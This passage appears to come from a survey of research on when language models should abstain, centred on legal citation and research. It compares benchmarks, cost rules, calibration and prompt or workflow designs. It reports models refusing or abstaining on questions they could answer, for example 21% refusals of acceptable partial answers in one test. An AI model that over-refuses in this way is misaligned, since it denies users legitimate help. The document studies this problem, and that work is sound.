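In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had already found a similar effect in older models. They assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, which have no known answer, start from a false premise, depend on recent events or personal opinion, or leave out something the model needs. For mathematics and science, the researchers took ordinary problems and deleted everything before the final question.

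Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, abstained on unanswerable questions 24% less often on average than the ordinary models from which developers had trained them. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on. The reasoning models often invented the missing part of the problem and then solved it.

The models expressed doubt more often in their written reasoning than in their final answers. A lawyer who reads only the finished memo would miss that doubt. Letting s1.1 reason for longer, up to 4,096 tokens, raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

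Two pairs of models are weak evidence for a general figure of 24%, and the judge that identified abstentions was right only 88% of the time. The finding is more convincing alongside PFaithBench, which used newer models and a different judge. Kirichenko and colleagues measured the effect of training a model to reason, while PFaithBench measured the effect of switching reasoning on, and their results mostly agree. Both fit the explanation that training on questions with checkable answers rewards attempts but never abstentions.

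AbstentionBench is less informative about over-abstention. Its main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. It also reports precision, the share of abstentions that were justified, which was generally high. But precision depends on the mix of questions. A model that abstains on 60% of unanswerable questions and 20% of answerable ones has a precision of 75% if the test has equal numbers of each. If there are nine unanswerable questions for every answerable one, its precision is 96%, although it still abstains on 20% of the answerable questions.

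### Questions without documents

Someone who asks a chatbot about the law without giving it any documents depends on the model to judge its own memory. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, test this with 6,000 difficult questions in six fields, including law and health. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The models get no documents and no search tool, and the prompt tells them that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. The researchers calculate

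Hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + abstained)

The formula excludes correct answers, so the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, not among all its answers. A wrong answer counts as a hallucination here even if the model offers it only as a guess.

In late 2026, the rates of leading models differed widely. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were both at 50%. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%. All the Claude and GPT figures are for maximum reasoning effort.

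The rate for OpenAI's models had been falling before that. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The rise with GPT-6.2 Astra shows that a newer version can guess more than the one it replaces. GPT-6.2 Astra still answered more of the questions correctly than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2.

A low rate is not enough to make a model useful. The lowest rate on an older Artificial Analysis leaderboard, *All evaluations*, was 1%, achieved by MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined to answer nearly every question. The company therefore also publishes an index that adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. One weakness of the index, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, is that a model that always abstained would score 0, which would have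 put it fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025.

The index also depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues proposed penalties of 3 and 9, which correspond to confidence thresholds of 75% and 90%, and these give a different ranking. The table's scores for a penalty of 1 are the published ones. The others are calculated from the published rates, and Opus 5.5's accuracy is calculated from its rate and its index.

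| Model | Correct | Wrong | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 46 | 42 | 29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 48 | 13 | −91 |

Opus 5.5 answers the most questions correctly and Carbon has the best index, but Argon is the best choice if a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good. That is closer to the situation of a lawyer about to file a brief. Someone looking for leads to check later might reasonably prefer Opus 5.5.

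The test leaves out much of what matters in legal work. The models receive no documents, so it cannot show whether they would stay faithful to a record or notice that it does not contain the answer. Every question has a known answer, so models never have to recognise that no court has decided a point. The test also does not measure over-abstention directly, because when Argon declines a question, the score does not show whether it could have answered correctly.

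### Missing facts in medicine and law

A medical question, like a legal one, can be unanswerable because it omits a fact the answer depends on. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but does not mention the dog's weight. The right response is to ask for the weight or explain how to calculate the dose.

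One of the benchmark's 20 datasets, MediQ, consists of medical cases with patient information missing. It produced some of the worst results, with recall close to zero, even though the researchers defined abstention generously. They counted any response that expressed uncertainty, added a caveat or pointed out what was missing.

In the closest legal test, by Afane and colleagues, systems correctly declined to decide only 15% of incomplete claims for unemployment benefits. The medical test used older models and a different judge, and its exam-style questions may push a model to pick a diagnosis, so the two figures do not show that models are worse at abstaining in medicine. The systems in the legal test were usually right when they had all the facts, so general errors about the rules do not explain their failure on incomplete claims.

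How hard it is to notice a missing fact probably depends more on the kind of fact than on the field. If a dose is given per kilogram, the patient's weight is obviously needed. But when a worker describes a pay cut, a reader who doesn't know the rule can't tell from the account that eligibility depends on whether the worker objected. Some missing facts in medicine are also hard to notice, such as a second drug that the patient forgot to mention.

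Researchers can also make an exam question unanswerable by deleting the correct option and leaving the wrong ones. This tests something different, because a knowledgeable model can work out the answer and see that it is not listed, but medical knowledge cannot reveal a weight that the question omits. Demir's test, in which the holding that a lawyer needs is missing, is a close counterpart in law.

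An unnecessary abstention usually wastes some of a lawyer's time, but in a medical emergency it could delay treatment. A hospital might therefore accept a lower confidence threshold for some questions than a law firm would for citations, even though a wrong answer can do more harm to a patient than to a client.

### Answering part of the question

Many good responses are partial answers. For example, a tenant may ask how many days the landlord has to repair the boiler when the search has found only the "reasonable time" rule. Responding "I don't know" would leave out that useful rule. The best response is that the landlord must act within a reasonable time and that the documents found do not set a number of days.

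Tests differ in how they score a response that gives an answer after a disclaimer. Kirichenko and colleagues count partial answers as abstentions, while the PFaithBench judge counts any response that ends with a concrete answer as an answer. If a model writes that the passage gives no date but that the year was probably 1852, the response is an abstention under the first definition and an over-answer under the second. Abstention rates from different tests are therefore comparable only if the tests define abstention the same way.

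*Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) scores partial answers separately. Its 72 invented tasks cover corporate due diligence (checking a company before buying it), compliance audits and security incidents. In each task, a system has to reach a conclusion from a set of documents, some of which the user may not be allowed to see. Due diligence is the closest of the three to a lawyer's work.

Tallam scores whether the answer is right, whether the system recognises that its evidence is incomplete, and how well it describes the gap. The main measure is

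Unsafe completeness rate = incomplete tasks answered as if complete, without a correct report of the gap / all incomplete tasks

In some incomplete tasks, the system should answer from the documents it can see and report what is missing. In others, it should report the gap and give no conclusion. Tallam ran three simple programs that each followed a fixed rule. None of them always refused, so the last row of the table is calculated from the same results.

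| Rule | Unsafe completeness | Right answers: due diligence | Right answers: audits | Right answers: incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer and never mention a gap | 100% | 58% | 67% | 58% |
| Always answer, with a rough report of any gap | 0% | 58% | 67% | 58% |
| Report the gap fully, and withhold the answer only where the task requires it | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always refuse | 0% | 42% | 33% | 42% |

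These figures follow from the rules and the scoring, so they are not evidence about language models. They do show why the benchmark needs more than one score. Reporting the gap removes unsafe answers as completely as refusing does, but it also keeps the answers that the available evidence supports.

The tests on real models are preliminary. In the 21 incomplete due diligence tasks, a version of Claude Haiku presented its answer as complete six times and GPT-4o did so once. Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B never did. But Llama scored 42% for right answers in due diligence and 33% in audits, exactly what a system that always refused would score, so its perfect safety score may mean only that it gave no usable answers. Claude Opus scored 68% and 62%, so it avoided unsafe answers while still doing part of the work.

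Claude Haiku's behaviour also changed with the type of task. In the security incidents it never presented an incomplete answer as complete, but it refused 21% of the time when a partial answer would have been acceptable. It would have seemed too cautious to a firm that tested it only on security incidents and too bold to one that tested it only on due diligence.

Gaps are easier to notice in these tasks than they usually are. In Tallam's published example, one of the visible documents includes a notice that restricted material has been left out. A trial record with a missing day of testimony may contain no such notice, and search results don't list the cases the search missed.

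The same example shows when a partial answer can mislead. A company is considering a deal involving Westbridge MedTech, and the visible documents suggest going ahead with caution. A hidden annex reveals an uninsured liability that should stop the deal. "Proceed with caution, but some documents are missing" would be faithful to the visible evidence, but it would wrongly encourage the company to go ahead. The safe response is to withhold the recommendation and name the missing annex. Similarly, if a later case may have overruled a legal opinion, a model can report what the opinion says, but it should not tell the client what the law is until someone has checked the later cases.

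## Missing legal authority and the cost of a wrong citation

A lawyer who searches for a precedent usually gets a list of candidates, which may not include the case that supports the point. Demir tested what models do when that case is missing, and measured how many wrong citations a lawyer can avoid by accepting more unnecessary checks.

### Removing the right holding

Demir started from CaseHOLD, a dataset built from published US court opinions. Each question shows a passage in which a court cites a case, with the bracketed statement of that case's holding removed. The model has to pick the missing statement from five options without seeing the cited case. The four wrong options are the most similarly worded holdings from other citations.

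Demir added a sixth option to all 5,314 test questions, saying that none of the listed holdings is the one the court gave. Demir also replaced the right holding in a random 1,670 questions (31%) with a real one from another case, so that "none" became the correct answer. For each replacement, Demir chose the holding that shared the most distinctive words with the original, up to a limit. On average, the replacements resembled the originals about as closely as CaseHOLD's own wrong options do, so they did not stand out.

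In one altered question, a court declines to introduce a remedy that seems fairer to the appellant in hindsight, and cites *In re Bernal*. The substituted holding is that pursuing a remedy too late is no different from raising a claim too late. It mentions remedies and sounds roughly relevant. All six text-generating models chose it, while three of the four decision models chose "none".

### Models that return probabilities

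A decision model takes a text and a question with fixed options, and returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. TypeSafe AI released the first one, Jev, in September 2026. It calls such models "System One", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) explains that Jev reads the whole input at once and produces all its output in a single pass. It can choose among up to 255 options, place something on a scale, or estimate the probability that a statement is true. TypeSafe trains Jev to make its probabilities match how often its answers are right, whereas preference training rewards answers that raters like.

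Jev cannot write text, so it cannot invent a case. It can still choose the wrong holding from a list, and it can abstain only if the list includes that option. A lawyer could therefore use it to check candidates from a search or another model. It is cheap enough to use on every citation. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, ran 346,009 requests for under $10.

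*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev with nine language models on whether a contract supports a given statement. Jev was the cheapest and fastest, but the language models that run on a provider's servers were more accurate.

### Two error rates for ten models

The first column of figures below covers the original five-option questions, and the others cover the version with the "none" option. The last column, calculated from Demir's published rates, counts every wrong holding a model chose, whether or not the right one was on the list.

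| Model | Accuracy, original questions | Chose a holding when none was right | Abstained when one was right | Wrong citations per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision models** | | | | |
| Jev 1.14 | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% | 18 |
| pplx-decider (Perplexity) | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% | 26 |
| d1-ultra (Liquid AI) | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% | 20 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% | 35 |
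| **Text-generating models** | | | | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% | 42 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% | 36 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% | 38 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% | 34 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 48 |

The text-generating models chose a holding in 38% to 86% of the questions where the correct one was missing. Accuracy on the original questions did not reliably predict how often a model would do this. Gemini 3.8 Flash and pplx-decider had nearly the same accuracy on the original questions, but pplx-decider chose a wrong holding far more often when the correct one was missing.

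Jev made this error least often, but it also abstained on about a quarter of the questions it could have answered. When the right holding was on the list, Jev chose a wrong one about 13% of the time, compared with 10% for Gemini. Over the whole test, the two models therefore made almost the same number of wrong citations, but Jev abstained unnecessarily six times as often. Jev would compare better in a setting where the right authority is missing more than 31% of the time.

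A user can set a decision model to abstain whenever the probability of "none" passes a threshold, rather than take its default answer. Demir set pplx-decider's threshold so that it abstained unnecessarily as often as Gemini (4.2%). At that setting, pplx-decider chose a holding in 42% of the questions that had no right one, down from 56.5% with its default answers. Gemini was still slightly better, at 38%, but pplx-decider costs about 1/55 as much.

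In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced the right answer with "none of the above" in 2,382 clinical questions. Jev 1.14 chose "none" in 66% of them, close to its 70% in Demir's test.

How often a model abstains may depend heavily on how the option to abstain is worded. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho used exam questions that offered both "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". Jev chose "None of the above" for 54% of the questions where it was correct, but chose "I don't know" for only 10.5% of the questions where that was correct. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol were similar, at 74% and 8.6%. Wording may not explain the whole gap, because the two options were correct for different questions, and many of the "I don't know" questions were about an organ that does not exist. Still, a legal tool should probably offer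 "none of these cases supports the point" rather than "I don't know".

### When to cite and when to abstain

Demir scores errors by letting a wrong citation cost *k* and an unnecessary review cost 1. An unnecessary review is a question that goes to a person although the right holding was on the list. The total cost is

k × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews

This score implies a rule for a single question. Let *p* be the probability that the likeliest holding is right, and *p_none* the probability that no listed holding is right. Citing the likeliest holding is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is k(1 − p). Abstaining costs 1 if the right holding was on the list, which has probability 1 − p_none, and nothing otherwise. The tool should therefore cite only when

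k(1 − p) < 1 − p_none

Suppose a decision model gives the likeliest holding a probability of 0.85, "none" 0.10 and the other holdings 0.05 between them.

| k | Expected cost of citing | Expected cost of abstaining | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 × 0.15 = 0.75 | 0.90 | Cite |
| 10 | 10 × 0.15 = 1.50 | 0.90 | Abstain |

Citing and abstaining have the same expected loss at k = 6. Under the penalty rule that Kalai and colleagues propose for exams, the choice depends only on *p*, because an abstention always earns the same score. Here it also depends on *p_none*. If the most likely holding has a probability of 0.60, the tool should cite up to k = 2.4 when "none" has a probability of 0.05, but only up to k = 1.6 when "none" has a probability of 0.35, since abstaining is then more likely to be right.

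The rule assigns no penalty to a correct abstention, although a lawyer would still spend time confirming that nothing on the list fits. If every abstention carries a penalty of 1, the tool should cite only when *p* exceeds 1 − 1/k, which is 80% at k = 5 and 90% at k = 10. This threshold leads to the same decisions in the example.

### Asking a second model

A lawyer can also ask two models and accept a citation only when they agree. Demir tested this with Gemini 3.8 Flash and pplx-decider on 3,720 of the questions. The check cut Gemini's wrong citations from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%, but raised unnecessary reviews from 3.0% to 12.7%. The cost per 100 questions depends on *k*.

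| k | Gemini alone | Gemini with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.4 + 3.0 = 21.4 | 9.4 + 12.7 = 22.1 |
| 5 | 92.0 + 3.0 = 95.0 | 47.0 + 12.7 = 59.7 |
| 10 | 184.0 + 3.0 = 187.0 | 94.0 + 12.7 = 106.7 |

The check prevents 9.0 wrong citations and adds 9.7 reviews per 100 questions, so it is worth using once *k* exceeds about 1.1. It adds only about 1% to the cost of running Gemini.

Demir reports that the share of correct outcomes barely changes, at 78.0% compared with 78.5%. That share counts an abstention as correct when the right holding was missing, so it does not measure how many usable citations the lawyer receives. With the check, the lawyer gets no citation for at least a third of the questions, up from a little over a fifth.

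Both models chose the same wrong holding in about half of Gemini's errors, and the check cannot catch those. Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) had one model propose verdicts on 300 general claims and another audit the evidence for them. Replacing the auditor with a model from a different family did not make the approved verdicts more accurate or more independent of the first model's judgement. They also cite a comparison of 71 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. A firm should therefore measure how often a particular pair of models makes the same mistakes before relying on their agreement.

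More cautious policies soon send most questions to people. At k = 10, the best policy for most of Demir's model pairs cut wrong citations to about 2% or less but sent more than half of the questions to a person.

### Whether 85% means 85%

The rule works only if the model is roughly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its accuracy. If the holdings it rates at 85% are correct only 70% of the time, the expected cost of citing in the example at k = 5 is 1.50 rather than 0.75, and the tool should have abstained.

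Researchers usually measure this with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by confidence, often ten, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy of bin − average confidence of bin|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with an average confidence of 95%, and 90% of those are right. It gives another 40 with an average confidence of 70%, and 60% of those are right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, so its confidence differs from its accuracy by seven percentage points on average.

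Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) in Demir's test was 0.056. Asking a text-generating model to state its confidence worked much worse. In a pilot on 1,000 questions, GPT-6 Luna had an ECE of 0.29, and when it chose a holding although none was right, its stated confidence averaged 91%.

A model that is well calibrated on one kind of question may not be on another. *System One Models for Wireless Decision-Making* (2026) makes the general point that calibration holds only for a particular set of data and conditions of use. In Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho's tests, Jev's ECE was 0.063 on medical exam questions and 0.141 on questions about research abstracts. A firm that wants to apply the rule to employment cases would have to check the probabilities on such cases.

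ECE also assesses only the probability of the option a model chose, while the rule requires the probability of "none" as well. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, tested Jev on statements whose exact probability followed from the information supplied. Jev's probabilities were off by an average of 24 points when it had to choose between "True" and "False", but by only 8 when it estimated directly how likely the statement was to be true.

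Porcedda shows how this could change a decision. If a mistake carries a loss of 100 and deferring to a person carries a loss of 45, a reported probability of 63% that a statement is true favours treating it as true, with an expected loss of 37. The corrected probability is 40%, which favours treating the statement as false. Demir's questions used the same multiple-choice format, but Porcedda's probability puzzles are very different from legal passages. Jev's low ECE on CaseHOLD also suggests that the distortion was smaller there.

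A lawyer cannot tell from calibration alone which answers to check. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures this kind of separation. Here it is the chance that a random question without a right holding gets a higher probability of "none" than a random question with one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The four decision models scored between 0.73 and 0.89. Jev scored 0.784 and pplx-decider scored 0.887, though pplx-decider rarely abstained by default.

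### Accepting only the confident answers

In selective prediction, a system accepts answers above a confidence threshold and passes the rest to a person. Two figures describe the result:

Coverage = accepted answers / all questions

Selective risk = wrong accepted answers / accepted answers

Raising the threshold usually lowers both risk and coverage. Plotting one against the other shows every available trade-off, so a lawyer could choose the highest coverage at a risk they can tolerate.

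A confidence threshold that is safe for one task can be dangerous for another. With a 90% threshold, Jev's answers were accepted on 52.9% of the medical exam questions, and 93.4% of those answers were right. On difficult diagnostic cases, its answers were accepted only 17.3% of the time, and 75.9% of them were right. Better calibration did not help much on the exam questions. GPT-6 Sol was less well calibrated than Jev, but with a threshold that accepted its answers on roughly half the questions, about 94% of them were right, about the same as for Jev.

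In *The Craft of Selective Prediction*, Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) applied the method to law, using 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They trained models to predict from the facts which rights a state had violated. Larger models were more accurate but tended to be overconfident. The most reliable confidence estimates came from running a model repeatedly with random parts of it switched off and comparing the results, which takes a lot of computation and requires access to the model's internals. The task is easier than predicting a pending case, because the facts come from the judgments, and courts often finalise them only after they know the outcome.

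### Guarantees from past cases

Conformal prediction uses past questions with known answers to set the threshold, and gives a mathematical guarantee. It returns a set of options instead of a single one. The user chooses an error rate α, say 10%, and the procedure runs as follows:

1. Collect *n* questions with known answers, for example 99.
2. For each one, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
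3. Sort the scores and take number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is the 90th smallest.
4. For a new question, keep every option whose own score is no higher than that.

Suppose the 90th score is 0.92. The cut-off is then 0.08, and the set contains every option with at least that probability. In the earlier example, that includes both the most likely holding (0.85) and "none" (0.10), so the tool should not cite. If the 90th score is 0.80, the cut-off is 0.20, so the set contains only the holding and the tool can cite it.

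The set is guaranteed to contain the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. If the new question comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls among the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated, although a bad model will produce large sets.

The guarantee holds only on average, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls marginal coverage. A tool could meet a 90% target by being right 95% of the time on common contract disputes and 50% of the time on rare maritime ones.

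The guarantee also applies to sets of answers, not to the single answer a lawyer would use. A medical study, *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026), came close to its 90% coverage target, but 72.7% of its predictions listed both possible outcomes and so could not be wrong. If coverage was 90%, more than a third of the remaining 27.3%, which named one outcome, were wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) aims instead to control the error rate among accepted answers, which is closer to what a lawyer needs.

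*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) tested a guarantee of that kind on 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Saka works at JudicialMind, a legal AI company. The system predicted whether the court had found any violation and accepted a prediction only if its error rate on past cases of the same kind was demonstrably low. With a target of 95% accuracy, it accepted 14% of cases and was right on 96.8% of them. The gain is modest, since always predicting a violation would have been right in 89.8% of the cases. The predictions in this part of the study were also based on word frequencies rather than a language model.

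The guarantee failed for the rarer outcome, "no violation". Saka repeatedly split the cases in half, setting the thresholds on one half and testing them on the other. Accuracy on predictions of "violation" missed its target in 1.5% of the splits, within the permitted 5%. For "no violation" it missed in 46%, because each half contained only about 50 such cases. A law firm would face the same problem with any unusual type of case. Even if a tool makes no errors, it takes 59 accepted answers to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 5%.

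All these guarantees assume that new questions resemble the old ones. In law, a court can overrule a precedent or a legislature can amend a statute overnight. A threshold set on last year's questions may then be wrong for the questions that matter most. Lawyers may also start asking the tool about new areas of law once they trust it.

### Training a local copy

Many firms cannot send client documents to an outside service. Demir therefore tested whether Qwen3-8B, a small open model that a firm can run on its own computer, could learn from Jev. Demir trained one version to reproduce Jev's probabilities on 10,000 CaseHOLD questions (a technique called distillation) and another on the correct answers. Training each version took about 90 minutes on one graphics card.

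| Model | Accuracy | Chose a holding when none was right | Abstained when one was right | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 43.6% | 21.8% | 58.1% | 0.504 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on Jev's probabilities | 63.8% | 31.2% | 24.6% | 0.025 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on correct answers | 74.9% | 38.1% | 7.2% | 0.023 |
| Jev | 63.9% | 30.1% | 26.2% | 0.056 |

The distilled model behaves much like Jev and is slightly better calibrated, although it was trained without the correct answers. It also inherits Jev's mistakes. Training on the correct answers gave better results for most purposes. The model trained that way makes about 20 wrong citations per 100 questions, compared with 19 for the distilled model, but it causes far fewer unnecessary reviews, so it does better overall unless *k* is well above 10. Distillation is more useful where nobody has labelled the correct answers.

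The untrained model chose a holding least often when none was right, ahead of even Jev, only because it answered "none" to most questions.

### What the test leaves out

Demir tested only one kind of missing authority, a holding replaced by a similar one. A lawyer may also find a case that has since been overruled or comes from the wrong jurisdiction, and the models could do better or worse on those. Missing statutes may cause different problems. *Beyond Case Law* withheld parts of fire-safety regulations and found that models adapted to that field were more likely to hallucinate than general models.

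The models also never saw the cited opinion, so the test measures whether they can tell which holding fits a passage, while a lawyer would have to read the case. They could sometimes answer from memory. Gemini picked the right holding 74% of the time when given only the case's citation and the five original options. But replacing the names and citations in the full passages with invented ones lowered the ten models' accuracy by only 0.5 to 5.7 points, so they did not depend heavily on recognising the case.

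The text-generating models were mostly small, inexpensive ones, and Demir set reasoning to the lowest level above none in those that support it. Larger models might abstain more reliably. More reasoning might not help, since it increased over-answering in most of the models tested on PFaithBench.

Nobody has measured *k* in legal research, so Demir's values of 1, 5 and 10 are only illustrations. The right value depends largely on what the lawyer does with the citation. If the lawyer reads every case before filing, a wrong citation does little more harm than an unnecessary lookup, and the second-opinion check is barely worth having. But a wrong citation in a brief filed unread, as Aarons's was, can lead to a fine and force a client to restart an appeal.

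## Instructions and workflows that tell a model to stop

Law firms and legal software companies rarely train the models they use, but they control the prompt and can build a program that determines when the model may write. A prompt can make a model abstain far more often without making it better at choosing when to abstain. A program that enforces a stopping rule is more dependable, as long as there is a reliable way to detect when the rule applies.

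### Offering "I don't know"

The simplest instruction tells the model it can answer "I don't know", and a stronger one also warns it about the consequences of errors. Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues tested both in *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) on 2,900 multiple-choice questions. Every question had an "I Don't Know/None of the Above" option, which was correct for half of them. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's results on 900 questions about Carnatic music, a South Indian classical tradition that few texts cover.

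| Prompt | Abstained when no answer was right | Correct when an answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Option only | 32.8% | 48.0% |
| Option and warning | 50.8% | 42.6% |
| Option and severe warning | 62.2% | 38.4% |

The severe warning nearly doubled correct abstentions. Based on the study's other figures, it also raised unnecessary abstentions from about 8% of answerable questions to at least 30%. Fewer than half of the extra abstentions replaced a correct answer, so the warning mostly suppressed wrong guesses. The models tested are long out of date.

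### When the option itself causes abstention

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 1,000 logic problems. Each problem stated facts that determined whether a conclusion was true or false, and the model had to say which. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their average accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Adding the same option to ordinary four-option questions lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

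When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose it almost as often. One response described using "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty."

To test whether the models could have solved the problems they declined, the researchers removed the option to abstain and asked again. The models were then right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If they knew some answers and guessed the rest, they knew about 32% of them (2 × 0.66 − 1), so about a third of the abstentions were unnecessary. The rest may reflect real uncertainty. GPT-5.4-nano declined 69% of the harder set of problems, but without the option to abstain it got only 52.5% of those problems right, no better than chance. It therefore had good reason to decline most of them, although the paper presents it as the clearest case against genuine uncertainty.

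The models' answers also depended on the content of the problem. On other problems, where the facts left the conclusion open, the models chose "Unknown" 85% of the time.

Ling and colleagues argue that a model's middle layers contain the right answer and that the last layers override it. In a small open model, Olmo-3-7B, they estimated the probability of "Unknown" at each of 33 layers. Offering "Unknown" as an answer option raised that probability sharply only in the last eight layers, and most strongly in the version trained to follow instructions. These estimates show when "Unknown" becomes likely, but the researchers acknowledge that they only inferred that the middle layers contain "True" or "False" and did not read this out directly.

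The models' written reasoning is also inconclusive. When the models abstained, a separate classifier found that their reasoning pointed to the right answer in 41% of cases and to the wrong one in 37%. There is good evidence that models decline some problems they can solve, but it is unclear at what point they lose the answer.

The effect largely disappeared in the bigger models of the one model family tested at several sizes. Developers of a legal tool that asks a model a yes-or-no question, such as whether a notice was valid, should still test the question with and without a third option on cases with known answers.

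### Stated thresholds and stop phrases

A prompt can also tell the model how confident it must be before it answers, as Kalai and colleagues propose for exams. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of four small open models and found that abstention depended on the prompt's wording and hardly at all on the stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of trivia questions. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

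Moon then let a program apply the threshold. The program prompted the model to estimate how likely its answer was to be right, corrected that estimate using questions with known answers, and released only answers above the threshold. At a 50% threshold, it released answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. With the "I abstain" line, the models answered only 7% of the questions, and 82% of those answers were right. But the program's advantage depended on the questions used for the correction. When these came from a different trivia set, the program could do worse at a 75% threshold than a model that always abstained.

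Larger models may follow thresholds better. The four commercial models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. But *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that telling models to use their confidence to avoid a penalty changed almost nothing. An instruction may also not transfer between models. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B was given a prompt written for GPT-4o and abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%.

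A required stop phrase, like the one in the three-ply test, lets software recognise an abstention without interpreting a paragraph of hedging. It doesn't help the model decide when to stop, and the software will miss an abstention if the model declines in its own words.

### A second agent that can stop the argument

Zhang and Ashley's reflective multi-agent method gives the decision to stop to a separate agent, meaning a model with its own prompt and role. It produces the same three-ply arguments about trade secrets, one ply at a time:

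1. A drafting agent writes the ply for the plaintiff or the defendant.
2. A factor analyst receives the draft, the factors of the cases and the outcome of each precedent. It first checks whether the current case shares any factor with the main precedent cited, and whether the side that cites the precedent won it. If either answer is no, it returns "requires abstention". Otherwise it returns "requires correction", with a list of false statements, or "valid argument".
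3. An argument polisher receives the draft, the factors and the analyst's report. It rates the draft's accuracy, strength and use of factors, and says whether the drafting agent should revise it and how.
4. If the draft needs changes, the drafting agent revises it once, and the analyst and polisher check it again.
5. The system outputs "TERMINATE" if the analyst has required abstention. Otherwise it outputs the polished ply and moves on to the next.

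A full argument can take 18 model calls, compared with one for a single agent.

The researchers generated 90 triples for each of three scenarios. Arguable triples supported an argument, non-arguable triples had no shared factors, and in mismatched triples each side's precedent had been decided for the other side. The system was supposed to stop on both mismatched and non-arguable triples. The researchers compared the method with a single agent, another whose prompt stressed accuracy and abstention, and two opposing agents without an analyst or polisher. Each cell gives the percentage of correct stops on mismatched triples, then on non-arguable ones.

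| Model | Single agent | Enhanced prompt | Two agents, no reflection | Reflective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 73 / 13 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 / 0 | 1 / 18 | 0 / 0 | 92 / 27 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0 / 6 | 9 / 11 | 1 / 7 | 88 / 88 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 1 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 92 / 42 |

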